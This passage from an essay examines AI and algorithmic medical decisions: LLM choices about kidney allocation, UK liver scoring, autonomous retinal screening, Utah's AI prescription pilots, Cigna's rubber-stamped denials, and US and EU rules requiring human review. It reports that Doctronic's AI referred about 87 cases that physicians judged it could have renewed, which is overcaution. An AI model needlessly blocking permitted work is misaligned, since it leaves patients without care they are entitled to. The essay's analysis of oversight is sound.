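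The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Like most people, the models usually preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer, the opposite of what most people chose.

The second test showed how the models weighed one factor against another. It described eight kinds of patient, who differed in age (young or old), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission), and asked for a choice between every possible pair. The 289 human participants generally put age first but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients'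 age or health.

A third test used pairs of patients that had divided people in an earlier study. Models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less to how long each patient had waited. Models and people agreed on easy pairs, where every factor favored the same patient.

The researchers also report that people chose against the majority in 17.3 percent of answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for the models, and conclude that the models hide reasonable disagreement. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure measures disagreement among people, while each model's figure comes from asking the same model 60 times. One person asked the same question 60 times might be just as consistent.

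Adding an option to flip a coin gave better evidence. People used it fairly often, while most models almost never did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used it most, did so much less than people. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. After further training on 3,960 human decisions, models that had never chosen the coin began to do so, but more than 60 percent of their flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient. They also did not flip on over three quarters of the pairs where the person had.

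That training did improve the models' predictions of people's choices. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58 to 77 percent accuracy when the coin was not an option. A decision tree, which is a simple set of yes-or-no branches, reached 78 percent with the same data. This is a strong argument against using a language model to allocate organs, since the tree was at least as accurate and patients could inspect it.

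News coverage in September 2026 misreported what the study had compared. The headline of Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) said that AI's answer differed from a human doctor's. But the university's own summary of *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes the human participants as people "with no specified medical training." The study therefore provides no evidence that AI and doctors disagree. Its researchers also say that they were not evaluating clinical allocation policies. Allocation formulas have largely replaced doctors choosing freely between two patients.

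Agreement with the public is not obviously the right goal either. Most participants favored patients with more dependents, which the UK liver score ignores. Seattle's experience with dialysis in the early 1960s is a good reason for caution about such factors. The city had too few machines, so a committee made up mostly of laypeople chose who would get treatment, and it considered applicants' income, marriages and churchgoing. The committee could weigh many factors at once, but it is now a standard example of how case-by-case human judgment can turn into a judgment of people's social worth.

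The liver scheme also avoids choosing between individual patients by chance, much like the models. NHS Blood and Transplant calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any remaining tie by registration number. No prediction of survival is that accurate, so two patients who are practically equal are ranked as if one clearly had more to gain. The scheme does use chance to divide livers between the main list and the list of less typical conditions. This gives patients on the second list a share without anyone having to compare itching with the risk of death. People chose the odds in advance and published them, which makes this lottery easier to defend than a coin flip by one uncertain doctor.

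### Rules and exceptions

Researchers can test a written rule in ways that they cannot test a committee. Attia and colleagues, for example, studied how the formula's predictions changed with age. A surgeon's slight preference for older patients might have gone unnoticed, even by the surgeon. In the United States, researchers studied more than 60,000 liver candidates to see whether a revised formula had helped women, who had been at a disadvantage under the old one. HCPLive (2026) reports that women at first got more offers and transplants, but the improvement did not last. Revising a rule may therefore not end a group's disadvantage, but researchers can check whether it did.

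Case-by-case review allows for patients whom a formula describes badly. In the United States, a transplant program can ask a national board for a different score, called an exception score, if it thinks the calculated one does not reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver, as OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains. OPTN is the network that runs American organ allocation. The British review recommended this kind of appeal. But a member of the transplant community complained to OPTN (2025) that someone listed at two hospitals can receive a different exception score at each. The patient's risk of death is the same at both, so at least one score must be wrong.

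The British appeals panel's results are more encouraging. Among adults who had a transplant after a successful appeal, 90 percent were alive five years later, compared with about 83 percent of adults receiving a first, non-emergency transplant under the standard criteria. This suggests that the standard criteria exclude some people who can do very well. It does not show that the panel's choices are better than those made under the standard criteria, because the two groups differ in age and illness.

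British doctors also have discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant offers these livers to centers instead of to named patients, and each center decides who on its list should have one. PSC Support calls this a "lifeline" for some patients, because doctors can give these livers to people who have missed out under the score. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Doctors have therefore been able to make up for some of the score's unfairness, but only by giving some of the patients it disadvantaged a riskier liver. The charity wants to keep the arrangement until the new scheme has been shown to work, which seems sensible, though it would be better to correct the score.

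### The surgeon's power to decline

Under the formula, the transplant surgeon still decides whether to accept the liver, weighing its risks against those of waiting for another. The surgeon may refuse it because it is too fatty or because the hospital is already busy with another transplant. The patient must also consent. When a liver is offered to a named patient, the surgeon can refuse it but cannot give it to someone else on the hospital's list. This lets the surgeon act on information the formula is least likely to include, such as the liver's condition that night, without being able to favor one patient over another.

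Surgeons use this power often. By September 2025, named patients had received 2,389 of the 4,419 livers that had gone to the main list outside the first wave of COVID-19, a little over half. Patients with named offers received a median of two, but 69 patients had received 11 or more, and one had received 34. Some offers fail because the liver turns out to be unusable, rather than because a surgeon refuses it. Still, a refusal is as irreversible as an acceptance, because the liver will usually go to somebody else, and a patient who dies waiting after several refusals has been harmed by surgeons' decisions. Manas' bulletin describes a program that reviews refusals of high-quality organs, with plans to extend it. Surgeons are thus accountable for accepting or refusing an offer, and the committees for the ranking.

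This division of accountability works for livers partly because patients compete for them. Someone has to compare the patients, and a surgeon who owes loyalty to one of them is badly placed to do it. A public rule lets each patient see that the same standard applied to everyone. Patients do not move up the list by wanting a liver more than others do, so a committee can answer for how a nation shares its livers without meeting them. The pancreas patient is not competing with anybody, and that decision should depend on the patient's own values, so a committee cannot set the treatment threshold unless someone has first asked the patient about those values.

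## Medical AI that acts without a physician, and laws that require one

A British surgeon can refuse a liver offered under the formula, but some medical software produces conclusions that reach patients without a physician checking them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed this since April 2018, when it authorized IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine that may give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes.

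### A retinal scan that no doctor reads

Staff in a primary care office take four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are clear enough and prompts the operator to retake them if not. Others look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A last step combines the findings into one result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy go to an eye specialist. The rest are due for another screening in a year.

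The trial behind the authorization, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the pictures for the system. A specialist reading center in Wisconsin provided the reference answers by grading wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by expert photographers. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identified) was 87.2 percent, against a target of 85 percent, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7 percent, against a target of 82.5 percent.

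Most of the 25 people the system missed had milder disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening retinopathy, or 47 of 51 when scans of retinal thickness also counted. One weakness of the trial is that 40 participants never got a reference grade. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, below the target. Another weakness is that Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

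Still, the system is probably better than what it replaces. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy and half of them see an eye doctor. If the doctors catch 73 percent of the cases they see, they will find about 37. If all 100 people had their eyes photographed at an ordinary appointment, the system would find about 87.

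An eye doctor, however, might notice signs of other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. The system was not designed to detect glaucoma, so these did not count as errors in its task, but about two of the six probably had the disease.

The system is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, a figure from the manufacturer. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how the result goes straight into the patient's record during the visit. The system decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist, who then decides on treatment. The 65 people it wrongly flagged in the trial would therefore have had an unnecessary appointment and perhaps some worry, since a doctor would have examined them before anyone treated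 them. The 25 people it wrongly cleared were not due for another check until the following year.

### What a company can answer for

Abràmoff told the American Medical Association that a doctor who uses the system is outsourcing the eye exam, so its creator should be liable for its performance. The company took this position early, and the association later adopted it as policy. According to Imaging Technology News, the company also bought insurance to cover injured patients. This arrangement is the opposite of the "liability sink" that English clinicians feared, though *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls it exceptional.

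A company is good at some of the things that accountability requires. Besides paying damages, it can correct a fault everywhere at once, whereas a physician who learns from a missed case improves one practice. (A bad update also reaches everyone at once, as the British liver scheme found in 2019.)

Answerability is harder, because accepting liability commits the company to paying a patient it has harmed but does not commit anyone to meeting him to explain the error. Suppose the system clears a man in the spring, and by winter he has lost the sight in one eye. The company could tell him that the system misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, and could perhaps show him which signs its detectors missed in his photographs. Many doctors could not say as much about their own mistakes. But his doctor never read the photographs, the engineers have never met him, and the company's lawyers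 may well advise everyone to say nothing until he sues.

Liability can also be a weak reason for a company to fix a fault. If a fault will blind ten patients, but only half of them find out why and win $600,000 each, the company will pay $3 million in damages. A $4 million repair would cost it more than that. Doctors carry insurance, so damages are a limited motive for them too, but a doctor can also lose a license and may have to face the patient. The company's closest equivalent to a license is its FDA authorization, which regulators can withdraw. A law could also require the company to name a clinician who explains each serious miss to the patient.

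For retinal screening, the gap is small enough to accept. A reading center can determine whether someone has retinopathy, and the patient's values hardly affect whether to see a specialist. Anyone who distrusts the result can ask for an ordinary exam. In the pancreas case, a company that offered only compensation and software updates would not give the patient the explanation they most need of why this operation was right for them.

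### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Michelle Mello. The office can suspend state rules for a company for up to a year at a time to test a product and learn whether the rules should change.

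A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, what else they take, and any side effects, allergies and recent tests. The system can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the price as $4 a renewal.

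In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI write new prescriptions for acne. It uses photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can choose only among treatments approved in advance. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Both pilots reduce oversight in stages. The table is based on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

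| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Review afterward | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Daily review, in a stage covering 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5 to 10 percent of renewals, monthly | A sample of prescriptions, weekly |

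The state has since made the first stage stricter for Doctronic, which must now complete 250 renewals in each group of medicines before that group can advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms for pilots like Nolla's than the news reports do. Under those terms, two physicians must approve each early prescription, and physicians and the AI must agree at least 95 percent of the time before oversight can loosen.

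The last stage is a different kind of oversight from the first, because checking a sample can show that a system has started to go wrong but protects few individual patients. If the AI wrote 10 bad prescriptions in 1,000 and physicians checked a random 10 percent, they would see one of the ten on average, with about a 35 percent chance of seeing none. The physicians are then accountable for the system, much as the liver committees are accountable for their formula.

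### Results and incidents so far

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun, and 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both could be right, since the board was describing how doctors should handle refills. A fair test would compare the AI with how doctors handle them in practice, including when they are busy.

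The state refused a day later because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This was a good answer to the board's worry about safety, but it also meant that the pilot was not yet testing autonomous AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began.

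According to the state's published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests and referred the other 280 or so to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. A second physician looked at those 65 and thought about 43 had been fine, which leaves about 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Physicians also thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases it referred.

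These numbers are encouraging for a cautious system, but they measure agreement, which would be perfect if physicians approved whatever the AI recommended. No second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If that holds up, it is more useful than the 91 percent agreement rate, because it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences among doctors.

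About three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found some vulnerabilities, and the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Because a physician was approving every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of what would happen without one.

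Nolla's pilot has just begun, and the main evidence for it is the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. Even if none of 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 170. For an acne cream, this evidence is probably good enough to continue the pilot, as long as patients who do badly can reach a doctor. The state requires that they can, free of charge and at any hour.

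The pilots' legal position is also unsettled. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

### The name on the prescription

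Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name. Utah officials say this guarantees that a practitioner is accountable for each order. They add that professional licensing standards still apply in full.

Under Doctronic's contract, however, the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover the claims itself. But after the pilot's first stage, the named physician may not have looked at the case before the drug was dispensed, cannot give reasons for the decision, and will not lose a license over it. This physician does not meet Parsons and Rodman's condition for owning a decision, which requires reasoning about it.

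The waiver is fair to the physician, since it would be wrong to discipline someone for a machine's judgment. But putting the company's name on the label would be more honest, because a patient who reads the current label will think a doctor made the decision.

It is also unclear who would pay damages. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs, mostly because no one has brought them the question. Doctronic's insurance reportedly holds its AI to a physician's standard, and Utah had the company rewrite its terms to clarify liability. Abràmoff's company settled the question more simply by accepting liability.

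### Whether reversibility explains where autonomy is allowed

Utah's office has adopted something close to premise 5 as policy. It is less willing to test an AI where errors would do more harm and be harder to undo. Nolla's limits fit this policy. Its AI may prescribe creams and gels that a patient can stop using at any time, but not isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away anyone who is pregnant. Bressman, a physician who is wary of the renewal pilot, agrees in Health Affairs (2026) that refills are less risky than diagnosis or surgery.

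The list of renewable drugs fits less well, because mistakes with some of them can cause injuries that can't be undone, even though a renewal is easy to cancel. The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence. It has announced no change to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and are also in the contract. A patient whose kidneys have weakened since the last prescription may need a lower dose of apixaban, and the old dose can cause bleeding in the brain. A patient who goes without the drug may have a stroke.

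A decision is correctable only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Patients can see their acne getting worse, but high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a patient on the wrong dose may notice nothing for years. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that when someone asks for more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure their blood pressure and Doctronic's AI cannot. For drugs like this, the periodic clinician visits that the pilot requires do more to keep mistakes correctable than the patient's ability to stop taking the tablets.

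Retinopathy is a similar case. Lost vision usually doesn't come back, so a missed diagnosis can have permanent effects. But repeating the screening every year makes most misses correctable, and the system is best at catching the few cases that progress quickly.

Some devices also act alone when the result is irreversible. An implanted defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without anyone's approval. If it fails to act, the patient may die. Doctors accept that it acts alone because waiting for a human would be worse.

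Reversibility explains a good deal about the pilots but much less about medicine as a whole. The important comparison seems to be between the machine's mistakes and the harm of requiring a person to decide. That harm is large when the heart has stopped, or when more than half of people with diabetes don't get eye exams as often as they should, and small for the pancreas patient, who can wait a week to talk to a surgeon.

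### Cigna's signatures

Other laws require a human to decide. Many American states have long required health insurers to have a doctor review a claim before denying it as medically unnecessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 article by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how the insurer Cigna met that requirement.

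Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for a given test or procedure. It batched the claims that did not match, and a company doctor signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told reporters. Reporters were also told that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

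Doctors need 100 hours to sign 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The company therefore paid far less for the signatures than real reviews would have cost.

Cigna replied that the process was simple sorting and not AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests, and that it did not prevent anyone from getting treatment because it took place after patients had received care. The denials left people with bills, so they do not show that the same doctors would have signed orders to withdraw life support as quickly. Patients could also appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 percent to do so, according to a document the reporters obtained. Most mistakes would therefore have stood, even though all of them could in principle have been corrected.

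The case is strong evidence that a physician can sign a decision without making it. Every denial had a named, licensed physician who was legally supposed to have made the decision but could not have given the patient any reason for it beyond the software's rule. Premises 3 and 4 were satisfied on paper, but this did not benefit the patients.

### California's rule for denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, which supporters called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

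The law lets insurers approve care automatically but not deny it. A similar rule for surgery would let a surgeon stop an operation that a system recommends but not start one that it doesn't. The insurance rule makes sense if wrongly denying a treatment is usually worse for the patient than wrongly approving one. This is often true, although a needless pancreas operation is an exception.

The law also requires that an insurer's tool "does not base its determination solely on a group dataset." Every prediction about a patient, including a doctor's, comes from what happened to other patients. The sensible reading is therefore that the tool must also use this patient's records, which Meehl would not have objected to.

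The new law would prohibit Cigna's practice, since a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not considered each patient's history, but it might not have stopped it. Cigna's doctors were already supposed to review claims, and it was reporters who uncovered the batch denials. The law sets deadlines for insurers' decisions and lets regulators inspect their tools, but it sets no minimum time for a review. To enforce it, regulators would have to check how long doctors kept each file open. The law also leaves out many patients whose employers pay for their care directly, because federal law exempts those employers from most state insurance rules.

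### Europe's two rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 would almost certainly apply to a hospital that let a system refuse someone surgery with no human involved. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If they are based on health data, they are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

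The exception for consent fits the idea that people can give up what others owe them, but someone who consents keeps the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. These rights work for a refused loan or an acne prescription, which a human can still change, but a human who intervenes after an operation can't undo it.

A human signature does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a doctor's signature might not exempt a hospital whose doctors almost always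 follow a system's output, though the court was not considering medicine.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither rule requires a person to approve each result. When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other features, however, the same article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators therefore could have required case-by-case approval in medicine too, but chose not to. A system like LumineticsCore could probably comply as long as somebody was able to monitor it and switch it off.

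These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including most diagnostic software.

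### What a meaningful review needs

A reviewer first needs enough time, and how much depends on the case. A physician can check a prescription for acne cream in a minute but needs more than ten to check a decision about life support. A regulator could not easily set the right time for every decision, but could require hospitals and insurers to record how long reviews take and publish the figures. Even without a defined minimum, a review of 1.2 seconds is clearly too short.

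The reviewer also needs information beyond what the AI gathered. Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so they could catch a bad inference but would rarely notice a question it had failed to ask. For an irreversible decision, the most important information is often what the patient wants, which a reviewer may be unable to learn from the file alone. Knowing the system's record on similar cases also helps, because reviewers who overrule a good system too readily make the results worse.

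Reviewers also need to be able to overrule a recommendation without being punished for it. In 2024 Rucker and Armstrong reported that Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for Cigna, said managers had pressed her to work faster and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna said it did not let its doctors rubber-stamp denials and expected thorough, independent reviews. Whatever happened at Cigna, a company that ranks its reviewers by speed penalizes them for taking time to think about a case.

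Utah's pilots may create a milder version of this pressure. According to the state's published answers, a company can loosen oversight only after physicians have agreed with its AI at least 95 percent of the time. If those physicians work for the company, each disagreement makes it harder for their employer to reach that threshold. The state would avoid this problem if it assigned and paid the reviewers itself. Agreement is also the wrong thing to reward, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be checking an excellent system or may have stopped reading.

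A hospital could test whether its reviewers are really checking cases by adding some with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. Staff would have to remove the planted cases before they reached a patient. If reviewers caught 2 of 50, the hospital would know that they were mostly signing off without checking, and that it should either give them more time or stop telling patients that a doctor had reviewed their case.
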